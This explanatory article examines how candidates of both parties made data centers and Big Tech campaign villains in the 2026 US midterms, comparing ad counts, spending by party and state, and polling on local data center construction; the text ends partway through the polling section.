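# Big Tech and data centers as campaign villains in the 2026 US midterms

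## What did the Guardian report, and how did data centers become an election issue?

Data centers are large buildings full of computers that store data, run online services, and train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. In the campaign for the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, candidates of both major parties advertised against data centers and the companies behind them, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which campaigns lump together as "Big Tech". The Guardian reported in an October 2026 analysis that hundreds of ads attacking data centers had aired in the previous two months, and that Republicans and Democrats were accusing each other of being pawns of the AI industry.

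Candidates from both parties have run ads linking their opponents to data centers. In Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown, trying to return to the Senate, spent millions over the summer on ads that branded the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). In Wisconsin the Republican candidate for governor, Tom Tiffany, nicknamed a Democratic opponent "Data center David Crowley" in an ad transcribed by AdImpact, a firm that records political ads and estimates what they cost.

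It is unclear who counted the ads for the Guardian, whether the count covered television, online ads or both, which search terms were used to find them, and what qualified an ad as an attack. *Big Tech Has Become the 'Ubiquitous Villain' of the 2026 Midterms* (2026), published by the progressive news site Common Dreams on October 22, describes the same pattern of both parties attacking data centers and the AI industry's influence. The article is tagged "reset-tech", presumably for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that researches online platforms and their effect on democracy. If Common Dreams was summarising the Guardian, Reset Tech may well have supplied the count. But the tag is weak evidence, since the site could just as easily have added it because the article quoted someone from the group.

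### What a count of ads can show

The Guardian's "hundreds of ads" could refer to distinct ads, which trackers count once however often they run, or to airings, which are single broadcasts. The finding is news only if it refers to distinct ads, since one well-funded candidate could air the same ad three hundred times in a few days. Hundreds of distinct ads is believable. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), using AdImpact's records, already reported 127 Democratic and 67 Republican ads from January to August, before the busiest part of the campaign.

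Taken that way, the count is decent evidence that the theme was widespread. The Washington Post also found AI mentioned on candidates' websites in at least 45 states, with data centers making up by far the largest share of the AI policies discussed, PBS reported. A line on a website costs almost nothing, so it is a weaker sign of commitment than a paid ad, but the websites include those of candidates who could never afford television ads.

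*The AI Election* (2026), a study by the Tech Oversight Project, found Democrats using what the group calls tech accountability messaging in 136 federal and governors' races. The group, which advocates tighter rules for large technology companies, treats the agreement of so many campaigns as decisive proof that the message helps, because campaigns poll, test and vet a message before they put hundreds of thousands of dollars behind it.

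The first half of the argument is sound, since airtime is expensive and a campaign that buys it presumably believes in what it airs. The second half is weaker. Campaigns of the same party hire from the same pool of pollsters and read the same memos, so 136 races are far from 136 independent tests. A test audience's reaction to a script is also quite different from a vote. Tech Oversight Project has a stake in the answer, since it wants Democrats to keep the message and act on it after the election.

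In NPR's figures, Democrats ran almost twice as many ads as Republicans, but the two parties spent nearly the same amount, so Republicans spent about twice as much per ad on average. The number of ads alone therefore makes Democrats look more dominant on the issue than their spending does.

The count also doesn't measure audience size. A statewide television spot and an online ad shown to a few thousand people each count once, and totals can differ greatly depending on which medium is counted. Greenwood (2026), in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*, reported an Absecon Group analysis that found more than 700 candidates running digital ads about data centers by late September, several times the number of ads in NPR's count. The two figures are compatible because Absecon's counts candidates while NPR's counts ads, and people running for minor offices can afford digital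 ads.

Search terms matter as much. A search for "data center" includes the occasional favorable ad, such as one from the Infrastructure Alliance of Texas that AdImpact singled out as an exception, and misses ads that attack Big Tech without mentioning data centers. Tech Oversight Project covered AI and Big Tech in general but recorded only the Democratic side, so these totals are not interchangeable.

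Political advertising of every kind also increases in the last months before an election, so a count of data center ads from those months, without the total number of political ads, doesn't show whether data centers were taking a larger share or simply growing along with the rest. Spending figures do suggest a late surge. NPR put spending at more than $45 million for January to August, while *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) put it at $173 million by October 31. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, most of the money was spent in September and October.

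### The buildings and the offices at stake

Companies ran data centers for decades without attracting much political notice. That changed because AI needs so much computing. To train a model, a company runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numerical settings over enormous quantities of text and images. Every answer the finished model gives takes more computing. PBS traces the building boom to the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2022, which set off worldwide demand for such products. Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to invest more than $700 billion in US data centers in 2026.

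Buildings on this scale need a lot of land and electricity. *Big Tech Ramps Up Propaganda Blitz*, an article on the industry's publicity efforts, cites an International Energy Agency forecast that the energy demand of US data centers will more than double by 2030. Developers looking for land moved deeper into rural America, where PBS found that they ran into an unusual alliance of conservative ranchers and farmers and left-leaning environmental groups. Both sides worried about waterways already short of water, pollution where food is grown, and the loss of farmland.

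A Politico analysis found 1,500 data centers planned or under construction in 232 of the 435 congressional districts, according to an opinion article in The Blaze, a conservative outlet. More than 200 were in the several dozen most competitive districts, which were likely to decide control of the House. Candidates there could film the site of a planned or unfinished data center for their ads, while most other complaints about AI are hard to show on camera.

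Midterms fall halfway through a president's four-year term. In 2026 voters chose the whole House of Representatives, a third of the Senate, and many governors and other state officials. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and Democrats hoped to win Congress back. The day after the vote, Hendrix (2026) reported in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* that Democrats had made historic gains in Congress, state legislatures and governorships.

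State and local offices matter at least as much as Congress for data centers. Counties and towns decide what developers can build and where, state legislatures grant tax breaks, and in most states a commission approves electricity rates. This helps explain why so much of the advertising appeared in governor's races.

Technology companies also had a large financial stake in the result. Brookings, a Washington research institute, warned before the vote that if several prominent backers of data centers lost, other politicians might embrace moratoriums, which are temporary halts to approving or building new centers. New York and many local communities had already done so. The large companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars expecting certain returns, and Brookings argued that a slowdown in building could disrupt their whole business model.

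Much of the money on both sides passed through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs paid for ads in this campaign, and some ads mentioned them. One example from Tech Oversight Project is an ad in North Carolina's first congressional district that attacked the Republican, Laurie Buckhout, for having the support of an AI industry super PAC.

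### From zoning fights to national campaigns

A decade earlier, a Democratic campaign against Big Tech would have seemed odd. Michael Scherer of the Atlantic, quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats’ Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026), recalls that for most of the past few decades Democrats presented themselves as the party of the digital future. Barack Obama went to Google's headquarters in 2007 to announce his presidential campaign's technology commitments. It was Republicans who complained about the industry, mainly about censorship on social media. Scherer dates the Democrats' change to January 2025, when the richest men in Silicon Valley appeared behind Donald Trump at his second inauguration, and thinks Trump's hostility to restraints on AI made it last.

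Past ads support this for Democrats. Tech Oversight Project counted just two ads by Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The group gives no matching figure for Republicans, who had more reason to run such ads in those years.

Opposition to the data centers themselves began separately, in local politics. The Blaze's writer describes opponents around 2024 turning up at county council meetings with homemade lawn signs, crude petition websites and budgets of a few thousand dollars. These were zoning disputes over whether a particular building could go on a particular piece of land, and they had little to do with party. As late as the end of October 2025, data centers were "a niche issue in a handful of local political fights", as the technology journalist Brian Merchant put it a year later in *Data centers, AI, and the 2026 elections. Ft. Paris Marx* (Merchant,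 2026).

National strategists got their first results to study in the November 2025 elections. In Virginia, the Democrat John McAuliff won a Republican seat in the state legislature after campaigning against Big Tech's demand for land and the rising utility bills he tied to data centers. In Georgia, Democrats won two Republican seats on the Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity rates. An opinion article in The Blaze blamed the Republican losses in both states on the party's defense of the industry. Its writer noted that Atlanta's stock of data centers had grown by 222 percent in two years, with more than 2,150 megawatts of new capacity under construction, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. He also complained that conservatives would have revolted if a Democratic president had pushed the building program, but Trump's support for it had silenced them and left Democrats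 free to define the issue.

On the other side of politics, Tech Oversight Project read the results much the same way. Its press release *Democrats Sweep Key Races Running on Big Tech Accountability* (2025) presents case studies of four races from southern Virginia to New York City. In it, the group's director, Sacha Haworth, called the issue a "cudgel" for Democrats to use against Republicans and the technology executives who back them. *Big Tech Ramps Up Propaganda Blitz* goes further and attributes victories "from New Jersey to Virginia" to energy costs and to Democrats' calls for more openness from companies planning data centers.

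The results don't support a claim that strong. The president's party usually does badly in such off-year elections, and a winner who talked about electricity bills might have won without mentioning data centers. McAuliff's win is better evidence because he built his campaign around data centers, but it is only one seat. It is still significant that a conservative columnist and a group courting Democrats reached the same diagnosis within weeks, even if each was using it to push a party in a direction they already favored. Campaigns planning for 2026 could use the diagnosis whether or not it was right.

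By December 18, 2025, six weeks after the vote, technology companies and lobbyists were spending millions of dollars on ads and campaigns to improve the image of data centers. *Data centers have a political problem* (Miller, 2025) linked this effort directly to alarm over candidates who had won by opposing new data centers. The companies wanted voters to see them as job creators. Their publicity seems to have achieved little by the following summer, when they were scrambling to put together new media campaigns for the same purpose.

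The Bulwark, a political news site, describes Democratic ad makers and strategists who began planning for the midterms in 2025 and wanted a villain other than Trump. They first used Elon Musk, then the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and some operatives suggested Vice President JD Vance or members of the Trump family. They ended up choosing data centers and the companies racing to build them.

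Brown in Ohio was among the first to use the issue in on-air ads. AdImpact also lists Rebecca Cooke and Marcy Kaptur, who are running for the House in Wisconsin and Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who is running for governor of Texas. All four are Democrats who were attacking Republican opponents. Tech Oversight Project believes that even in January 2026, the number of such ads to come would have shocked people who follow politics and technology for a living.

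By July, data centers were an issue in more than a few races. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, wrote in the Guardian on July 9 that opposition to AI data centers had become "a primary theme in US politics", which they found surprising because it did not follow party lines. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), they grant that communities should weigh a project's benefits against its costs, but they worry that a fight over buildings draws attention away from the power that AI companies are gathering. Merchant sees less conflict between the two concerns. He objects to commentators who attribute the backlash to people not wanting something ugly near their homes, and thinks the buildings represent what Americans dislike about their economy and their democracy. Campaign ads that pair a data center with a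 billionaire are closer to Merchant's view.

By early August, opponents of AI data center expansion had held a nationwide protest. In July, Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor of Ohio, proposed a "conditional moratorium" on new data centers. She warned that her Republican rival, Vivek Ramaswamy, could not be trusted to protect communities from "his fellow big-tech billionaires".

Ramaswamy's answer shows how quickly the politics of data centers were changing. OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) reported that by August 8 he had released a statement that said data center companies had "badly failed to earn the trust" of Ohioans and listed complaints about electric bills, noise, pollution and unclear economic benefits. He even wanted the companies to pay nearby residents' power bills. Ohio's two candidates for governor were now arguing over who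 would be tougher on the industry, and accusing an opponent of being close to it was one of the few ways left to distinguish them on the issue.

On August 19, Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026) disclosed a memo from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate. The committee conceded that Democrats had made data centers a "centerpiece" of their campaign against Husted, and that the attack was working. It called data centers "a sleeper issue for the entire election cycle" and warned that if Husted lost and data centers were blamed, politicians elsewhere would avoid future projects. The committee had a reason to exaggerate the threat, since it wanted AI companies to address the backlash, but the admission still carries weight because party committees are usually reluctant to say that an attack on their own senator is succeeding.

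Other Republicans were already campaigning on data centers. In the week or so before August 23, Mike Rogers, the party's nominee for the Senate in Michigan, came out for a one-year moratorium on data center construction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that candidates of both parties were running television ads about data centers in the races for governor of Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Florida. These include Tiffany's attack on Crowley and a similar ad by Stacy Garrity, the Republican running for governor of Pennsylvania.

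The Guardian's two-month count begins at about this point, when both parties had taken up the charge. It leaves out the spring and early summer, when Democrats such as Brown and Hinojosa took it up before Republicans did.

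## How many ads attacked data centers, and who paid for them?

By October 31, 2026, campaigns and outside groups had spent $173 million on general election ads about data centers, almost all of them negative. Democrats spent $140 million of this, or about four fifths, while Republicans spent $28 million and independents $5 million. Otterbein and Thompson obtained this count, the largest and most recent, from AdImpact. It supports the Guardian's finding that both parties used the theme.

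Other counts are much smaller, including those from NPR, the Absecon Group, Tech Oversight Project, AdImpact and the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. Some ended in August, some covered only certain media, and some counted campaigns or races instead of money. AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026), posted in late August, covers ads on broadcast stations. Pew's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (Lieb, 2026) analyzes ads on those two platforms.

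| Source | Period | Media | Unit counted | Total | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR, with AdImpact data | January to August, primaries included | Not itemized | Ads mentioning data centers in races for governor, House and Senate | Over $45 million; 194 ads from the two parties | Over $22 million Republican, over $21 million Democratic; 67 and 127 ads |
| AdImpact | To late August | Broadcast stations | Ads the firm tagged as being about data centers | $7.6 million; over 15,000 airings | 73% of spending Democratic, 26% Republican |
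| Greenwood, reporting Absecon's analysis | 2026 to late September | Meta and Google platforms | Campaigns for any office | 717 campaigns; $3.26 million | 342 Democratic, 236 Republican, 58 other |
| Lieb, for Pew | July 27 to October 24 | Facebook and Instagram | Spending on political ads mentioning data centers | Almost $12 million | Of ads promoting a candidate, 72% Democratic, 15% Republican |
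| Tech Oversight Project | July 1 to October 30 | Broadcast TV and radio; Meta and Google ad libraries | Races for governor, House and Senate with "tech accountability" ads | 136 races | 125 Democratic campaigns, 28 Republican |
| Otterbein and Thompson, with AdImpact data | General election, to October 31 | Not itemized | Spending on ads about data centers | $173 million | $140 million Democratic, $28 million Republican, $5 million independent |

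Adding the rows together would count many ads several times, since one Sherrod Brown ad could appear in all six.

NPR's monthly figures are the closest check on the Guardian's count of distinct ads. NPR found a handful of ads mentioning data centers in January, 62 in June, more than 110 in July and about 164 in August. The figures for June through August add up to more than the 194 ads that the two parties ran all year, so NPR presumably counted an ad again in each month it ran. Even so, August alone came close to "hundreds", and spending rose steeply afterward. The Guardian's number therefore seems right, or if anything too low, for the two months before the election.

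### What the trackers and ad libraries measure

AdImpact's dollar figures are estimates, and they include the full price of any ad that mentions data centers, however briefly. In August a group called Believe in Wisconsin spent $634,795 on an ad for David Crowley, the Democratic nominee for governor. The ad promised that he would lower costs, make housing affordable and stop data centers from raising energy bills. The full $634,795 counts toward NPR's total, though only one of the three promises was about data centers. The $173 million is likewise better understood as the total price of ads that mentioned data centers, including those that also covered other subjects.

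Spending totals can differ several-fold depending on which ads qualify. In early September, MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* cited an AdImpact figure of $7.6 million for television ads about data centers. NPR used AdImpact's records for nearly the same months and got a total six times as large.

AdImpact's $7.6 million figure and NPR's count can both be right. According to AdImpact's own post, the $7.6 million covers only broadcast airings, so it excludes cable, streaming and online ads. MediaPost left out that limit. AdImpact also tags each ad with no more than three issues. An ad that covers taxes, crime and corruption and then mentions a data center may not get the data center tag, but it still belongs in NPR's count of ads that mention the subject.

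AdImpact's count appears to leave out some large ad purchases. Brown's campaign topped the list of advertisers in AdImpact's post, with $2.4 million. Yet NPR found that a committee supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican nominee for governor of Florida, had paid more than $2.5 million to air a single ad. It also found that ads mentioning data centers in Georgia's race for governor had cost $12.8 million, more than AdImpact's total for the whole country. Either these ads ran largely outside broadcast television or AdImpact's reviewers judged them to be mainly about something else. The second explanation fits Georgia well, because the ads there used data centers as one piece of evidence for a candidate's alleged corruption.

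The public ad libraries that Meta and Google maintain hold the ads themselves, including those from candidates too obscure to appear in television tracking. But Meta publishes spending only as a range. Pew used the midpoint, so it would count an ad listed at $100 to $499 as about $300. This is reasonable for a large total, though it will overstate spending if most ads fall near the bottom of their range.

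Pew's collection contains 20,751 ads that ran between January 1 and October 24, about a hundred times as many as NPR's. The difference is mostly because online advertisers often run many versions of one message for different audiences, and each extra version is cheap to make. The public didn't necessarily see a hundred times as much advertising on Facebook as on television.

Pew used a language model to classify each of 20,751 ads by its stance on data centers, its themes and the candidate it promoted. In a check against 300 ads that trained people had labeled, the model reached 95 percent accuracy and an average F1 score of 0.88 across categories, according to *Political ads about data centers turn sharply negative, Pew analysis finds* (2026), a summary by the local news site FingerLakes1.com.

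The F1 score matters more than the accuracy here. Suppose that 3 of every 100 ads support data centers. A model that never labeled any ad supportive would still be right 97 percent of the time, while missing every ad of the kind that researchers were looking for. The F1 score penalizes this. It combines precision, the share of ads given a label that deserve it, with recall, the share of ads deserving the label that receive it:

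F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model with no recall scores zero. An average of 0.88 is good enough to trust the broad finding that critical ads greatly outnumbered supportive ones. It gives less reason to trust small changes in a rare category, such as the drop in supportive ads from 8 percent in September to 3 percent in October, because a sample of 300 may contain few supportive ads to test the model on.

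Absecon, a public affairs firm, used the same kind of archive but counted campaigns. Its figure of $3.26 million is closer to the part of Pew's $12 million that went to ads promoting candidates, which was 39 percent, or about $4.7 million. Pew's period included most of October, when campaigns advertise heavily, while Absecon's ended in September. Absecon also included Google's platforms and the earlier months of the year, but the two estimates are of the same order of magnitude.

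Absecon's counts of Democratic, Republican and other campaigns add up to 636, not the full 717. The party breakdown probably covers only the campaigns that criticized data centers or wanted more regulation of them, since Absecon also counted 636 of those. The other 81 campaigns are too few to change the breakdown much.

### Tech Oversight's 136 races

Tech Oversight Project did not have records from AdImpact or its competitor iSpot. The group searched the closed captions of television and radio broadcasts for technology terms near a "paid for by" disclaimer, reviewed the matches and kept one copy of each distinct ad. It then searched the Meta and Google ad libraries.

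This misses a lot. The monitoring service covers only some stations and no streaming television, and Google's library doesn't allow keyword searches, so a researcher has to know an advertiser's name to find its ads. Captions also leave out words that appear only on screen. One of Crowley's ads, for instance, shows "Big Tech" on screen as he demands that someone pay.

The group argues that any undercount only strengthens its results, which is true for the total number of races but not for the balance between the parties, because it may have missed more of one party's ads than the other's. In the online libraries, it gave priority to candidates and to prominent committees "like End Citizens United and League of Conservation Voters", both of which mostly support Democrats, so its search would tend to find Democratic ads.

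The search terms, however, push the total up. They include "data center" and "big tech", but also "surveillance", "online safety", "kids online" and similar phrases. An ad about protecting children from social media could put a race on the list without mentioning data centers, and so could an ad about government surveillance unless a reviewer excluded it. A broad definition suits a group that campaigns against the large technology companies. The 136 races are good evidence of a wide range of complaints about technology companies, but not a count of races with data center ads.

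Nor did only Democrats use the theme in those races. The group's introduction refers to more than 130 Democratic campaigns, but its own tally lists 125, plus 28 Republican ones. Since the two add up to 153 and there were only 136 races, some races must contain both:

125 + 28 − 136 = 17

The same subtraction works for each office.

| Office | Democratic campaigns | Republican campaigns | Races | Races with both |
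|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 91 | 18 | 100 | 9 |
| Senate | 16 | 2 | 17 | 1 |
| Governor | 18 | 8 | 19 | 7 |
| Total | 125 | 28 | 136 | 17 |

Both the Democrat and the Republican used the theme in at least 17 races. That number would be slightly higher if any race made the list only because of an independent's ad. If it is exactly 17, only the Democrat used the theme in 108 races, and only the Republican did in 11.

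The Guardian described contests in which both sides campaigned against the technology industry. These made up about one in eight of the contests that Tech Oversight found, but they were much more common in races for governor, at 7 of 19. In Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, the two candidates for governor attacked each other over the industry, while in most House districts on the list only the Democrat made such attacks.

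Tech Oversight also found ads on the theme in every governor's race that the Cook Political Report, an election forecaster, called a toss-up, and in 86 percent of toss-up Senate races. In the House, it found them in 74 percent of the Republican-held seats that the Democrats' campaign committee was trying hardest to win, but in only about half of the seats where the committee was defending a vulnerable Democrat. Challengers seem to have found the message more useful than incumbents did, which makes sense because it criticizes what people in power have allowed.

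The group is less reliable on spending. It cites $60 million "by some estimates" for ads on AI and tech accountability together. That figure covers a wider subject, but it is only about a third of what AdImpact recorded for data centers alone by the end of October. It probably dates from earlier in the campaign.

### From near parity to five to one

By the end of August, Republicans had spent slightly more than Democrats, according to NPR. In the general election figures from October 31, Democrats had outspent Republicans five to one. Republicans also kept spending after August. Their $28 million for the general election is more than they spent on primaries and general election contests combined in the first eight months of the year.

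Much of the early parity came from Republicans attacking other Republicans. More than half of the party's spending in NPR's count, or at least $11 million, was in Georgia. Six of the nine ads in that state's race for governor urged voters to reject Burt Jones, the Republican lieutenant governor, who lost the nomination to the healthcare billionaire Rick Jackson in a June runoff. Georgians for Integrity, a group that had spent millions attacking Jones since 2025, ran some of the ads against him. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Donalds's expensive ad in Florida also ran in a Republican primary.

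Georgia accounted for about 30 percent of the spending NPR counted, or some $13.5 million, of which Republicans must have spent at least $11 million. Subtracting Republican spending in Georgia and Donalds's $2.5 million from the Republican total of $22 million leaves roughly $6 million to $8.5 million. Democrats, at $21 million, would then lead by roughly 2.5 to 3.5 to one.

The calculation probably removes slightly too much, because some of the Georgia money may have gone to ads after the runoff. It also includes Democratic primaries, which NPR didn't separate out. But AdImpact's broadcast figures support the calculation. Georgia's big advertisers aren't among the leading spenders in that data, and Democrats already had 73 percent of the spending to Republicans' 26 percent, or 2.8 to one.

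Georgia's fall in the spending rankings is stronger evidence still. Its race had drawn more spending than any other for governor, Senate or House through August. But in the general election, spending was highest in four Rust Belt states, and Texas came fifth with just over $11 million, so Georgia's total was lower than that. If the subject had mattered in Georgia for its own sake, the spending should have continued into the autumn. It seems instead to have been a line of attack in one very expensive nomination fight.

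Primaries explain the shift from near parity to roughly three to one, and the general election in Ohio matters most for the rest of the change. Democrats spent nearly $28 million on data center ads in Ohio, about as much as Republicans spent in the entire country, while Republicans spent nothing in the state. Without Ohio, the national ratio would be four to one.

Subtracting one total from the other would not give what each party spent in September and October. States hold their primaries on different dates, so the general election period began in spring in some places and in August in others, and ads from the summer can appear in both totals. NPR also left out races for state legislatures and counties, which AdImpact tracks. Based on NPR's total, campaigns for governor and Congress had spent at most about $45 million by the end of August. Well over $100 million of the $173 million must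 have come later, unless local races had been far more expensive than AdImpact's August list suggests.

Two other sources support AdImpact's late ratio of about five to one. Pew found that 72 percent of the Facebook and Instagram ads that promoted a candidate were for Democrats and 15 percent were for Republicans, also close to five to one. The campaigns Tech Oversight found split about 4.5 to one, although its search may have favored Democrats.

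Absecon's figures are very different, with only about 1.4 Democratic campaigns for each Republican one. The firm counted a candidate for county commission who spent $200 on Facebook the same as a candidate for the Senate, and most of the campaigns it found spent less than $500. It also counted candidates who lost primaries, such as Perry Johnson, a Republican who called for a moratorium while running for governor of Michigan.

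This is the best support for the Guardian's account of two parties attacking the same target. Hundreds of Republicans, many of them candidates for minor offices, bought at least a small ad on the subject. The party's large spenders were far less willing to fund such ads in a general election.

### Who bought the ads, and where

Six advertisers accounted for about 62 percent of the $7.6 million in broadcast spending. According to AdImpact, Brown spent $2.4 million, almost a third of the total, and Believe in Wisconsin spent $926,000. Four others each spent between $292,000 and $394,000: the House candidate Paige Cognetti and the state senate candidate Tom Jones, both in Pennsylvania; the Michigan House candidate William Lawrence; and Come and Take It PAC.

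Online spending was nearly as concentrated. Five campaigns accounted for 43 percent of the money in Absecon's analysis. Brown's campaign again spent the most, with $437,238 on Meta and YouTube. Only eight campaigns spent more than $100,000.

On Facebook and Instagram, however, ads that promoted no candidate made up 61 percent of the spending Pew counted between late July and late October, and advocacy groups typically paid for them. A count limited to candidates' campaigns, like Absecon's, therefore misses most of the spending on those platforms.

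The six early leaders on broadcast television were campaigning in a handful of states. Spending stayed concentrated, with about $95 million of the $173 million, or 55 percent, going to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. All four have industrial regions that lost factories over several decades. Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania have been swing states in recent presidential elections, and Ohio had a close Senate race.

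The number of data centers in a state is a poor guide to how much campaigns spent there. Cleanview, a market intelligence company cited by Otterbein and Thompson, found 80 data centers operating in Ohio and 140 planned. Pennsylvania had 16 operating but 273 planned, the third-highest number of any state. Texas had the most planned but saw a fraction of the advertising that Ohio did, and Virginia, which had the second most, was not among the five states with the highest spending.

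Close elections seem to have mattered at least as much. Pew found that advertisers on Facebook and Instagram generally spent more where the major races were close and where companies had built or planned more data centers. States such as Pennsylvania and Ohio have both, so the two explanations are hard to separate. In Pennsylvania, most voters who worried about data centers were worried about planned ones, which suggests that a data center can become an issue before it is built.

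A single project could prompt heavy ad spending. In the Philadelphia suburbs, where Montgomery County residents had fought a planned cluster of data centers, campaigns spent more than $4 million on data center ads in one state legislative race. That was as much as in some of the country's leading contests for governor or the Senate. The national ratio of spending between the parties is an average of very different contests. The two parties spent about the same amount on these ads in the Pennsylvania race, while Republicans spent nothing on them in Ohio.

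Ad spending also varied by office, and races for governor drew the most, as the states' power over construction would suggest. Through August, NPR found about $32 million in ad spending in races for governor, $8 million in House races and $5.3 million in Senate races. Ohio was the exception among Senate races, with high spending.

### How hostile the ads were

Otterbein and Thompson asked AdImpact, which catalogs political ads, for any commercial that made an overtly positive case for data centers, and it couldn't identify one. However, AdImpact's own August post had included the favorable ad from the Infrastructure Alliance of Texas. The firm may no longer have counted that ad because it also tied the expansion of data centers to Governor Greg Abbott. Either way, one disputed ad changes the overall picture very little in a $173 million market.

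Some advertising from outside candidates' campaigns supported data centers. An industry coalition was running image ads in seven states by July, according to OPB's *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (2026). Pew found that 56 percent of ads that promoted no candidate opposed data centers and 13 percent supported them, while fewer than 1 percent of candidates' ads were supportive. Similarly, Absecon found that 10 of the 685 campaigns that took a clear position defended data centers.

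In January, supportive ads were more common than critical ones on Facebook and Instagram, at 42 percent to 31 percent. By May, 6 percent were supportive and 57 percent were critical. Pew's monthly figures show that the shift in tone was over by early summer, although the title of its analysis describes the ads as increasingly critical. The critical share peaked at 64 percent in June and was back down to 57 percent in October.

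Supportive ads almost disappeared over the same months, and the share of ads that took no clear side rose from 27 percent in January to about 40 percent by October. Spending kept growing until the election, but the proportion of hostile ads did not.

An ad can criticize data centers without attacking an opponent. AdImpact classifies ads by tone, and in its August post, the roughly $2 million spent against Jon Husted, Brown's opponent, made up 72 percent of all spending on negative data center ads. That implies about $2.8 million in negative ads, a little over a third of the $7.6 million. Much of the rest presumably went to ads that compared two candidates, or in which a candidate promised to protect people from data centers, as Donalds did. The Guardian's "ads attacking data centers" may include such promises, but a count of ads attacking an opponent over data centers would be smaller.

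Of the ads Pew collected, 30 percent mentioned corporate involvement, 24 percent energy use, 17 percent environmental effects and 15 percent water. Critical ads were especially likely to mention technology companies or utilities, while supportive ads more often discussed jobs.

### A small part of midterm advertising

The $173 million total for data center ads was a small share of spending in the most expensive midterms on record. Axios' *2026 midterm elections projected to set new advertising record* (2025) reported that AdImpact expected $10.84 billion in spending on political and issue ads, compared with $8.9 billion for the 2022 midterms. AdImpact later raised its projection to $11.6 billion, according to a notice on its website, and data center ads make up 1.5 percent of that figure.

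The comparison understates the share spent on ads about data centers, since the $11.6 billion includes primaries and the $173 million doesn't. But even if only half of the projected money went to the general election, these ads would account for 3 percent of it.

A comparison with an earlier total gives a similar result. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political ads, put spending on them at almost $3 billion through August 9 in *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026). NPR's $45 million would be about 1.5 percent of that, and slightly less if the Wesleyan total ran to the end of August as NPR's did.

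In late August, AdImpact ranked data centers 43rd out of 78 issues for the election cycle, between foreign policy and fundraising. The ranking was cumulative. Of the roughly 15,000 broadcast airings of data center ads that AdImpact had tracked by then, more than 12,000 ran in July and August, so the issue would have ranked higher in a list for the summer alone. Most of the spending was still to come, so data centers very likely finished the campaign well above 43rd, though probably still far below the leading issues.

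President Trump came up in ads far more often than data centers did. Wesleyan Media Project (2026) found that, between January 2025 and mid-June 2026, 73 percent of broadcast ads from Republican House candidates and 53 percent of those from Democratic House candidates mentioned him. Even Joe Biden, whom the project described as an afterthought for most advertisers, came up in 5.9 percent of Republican airings in its August analysis. These figures are shares of ads, not of money, so the comparison with data centers is loose, but the difference in scale is plain. In the same August analysis, House Democrats concentrated on the cost of living and Republicans on crime and taxes.

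Political ads mentioned data centers much more often in some places than the national average suggests. Pew estimated that about 14 percent of political advertising aimed at Facebook and Instagram users in Wisconsin since late July had mentioned data centers, the highest share of any state. Advertisers had spent more than $1 million on such ads on the two platforms in each of Ohio, Wisconsin and Texas. Data centers could fairly be called a dominant theme in Wisconsin or in Brown's campaign, but not in the midterms as a whole.

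### What candidates said when it cost them nothing

All of these counts depend on who had money to spend, unlike the Washington Post's analyses of candidates' websites and online posts. Post reporter Clara Ence Morse described their results to Desjardins and Anderson of PBS on August 26.

On their websites, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to mention AI and were more negative about it, while Republicans tended to stress national security and the need to beat China. Ence Morse still thought neither party had settled on a position, because candidates' views on AI were harder to predict from their ideology than their views on abortion or immigration would be. That fits Absecon's finding of many Republican critics in small races.

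The Post's analysis of posts from 2024 to 2026 found that candidates' comments about data centers had gone from mostly positive to mostly negative. Accounts differ on which party was harsher. Brookings wrote that Republicans were more negative than Democrats, but Ence Morse said that her colleague Jeremy Merrill had only just found Republicans becoming more negative than positive, a change Democrats had made earlier.

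Her account is probably more reliable than Brookings's, since she worked on the Post's coverage and Brookings was summarizing it in a sentence. The timing of the ads also supports her account. She dated the Republican change to "the last few weeks", and AdImpact reported at about the same time that Stacy Garrity, Tom Tiffany and other Republicans had launched ads in the previous two weeks tying Democratic opponents to data centers.

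## Why did both parties pick this target?

Public opinion turned against data centers before most of the ads ran. In September 2025 Americans were about evenly divided over having one built near them. A year later most polls found a majority opposed, and several found that most Republicans were opposed too. About half of Americans also trusted neither party on AI, so candidates on both sides could attack the industry without first overcoming the other party's reputation on the issue.

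### How opinion moved

Heatmap, a news site about energy and climate, told voters that data centers are facilities that power the internet, apps and AI, then asked, "Would you support or oppose a data center being built near where you live?" In September 2025, 44 percent were in favor and 42 percent were against. By early 2026, support had fallen to 28 percent and opposition had risen to 52 percent. By August 2026, 75 percent were against, including 61 percent who were strongly against, Common Dreams reported. Brookings presented the September 2025 result as a split over building data centers in general, but Heatmap had asked about one nearby.

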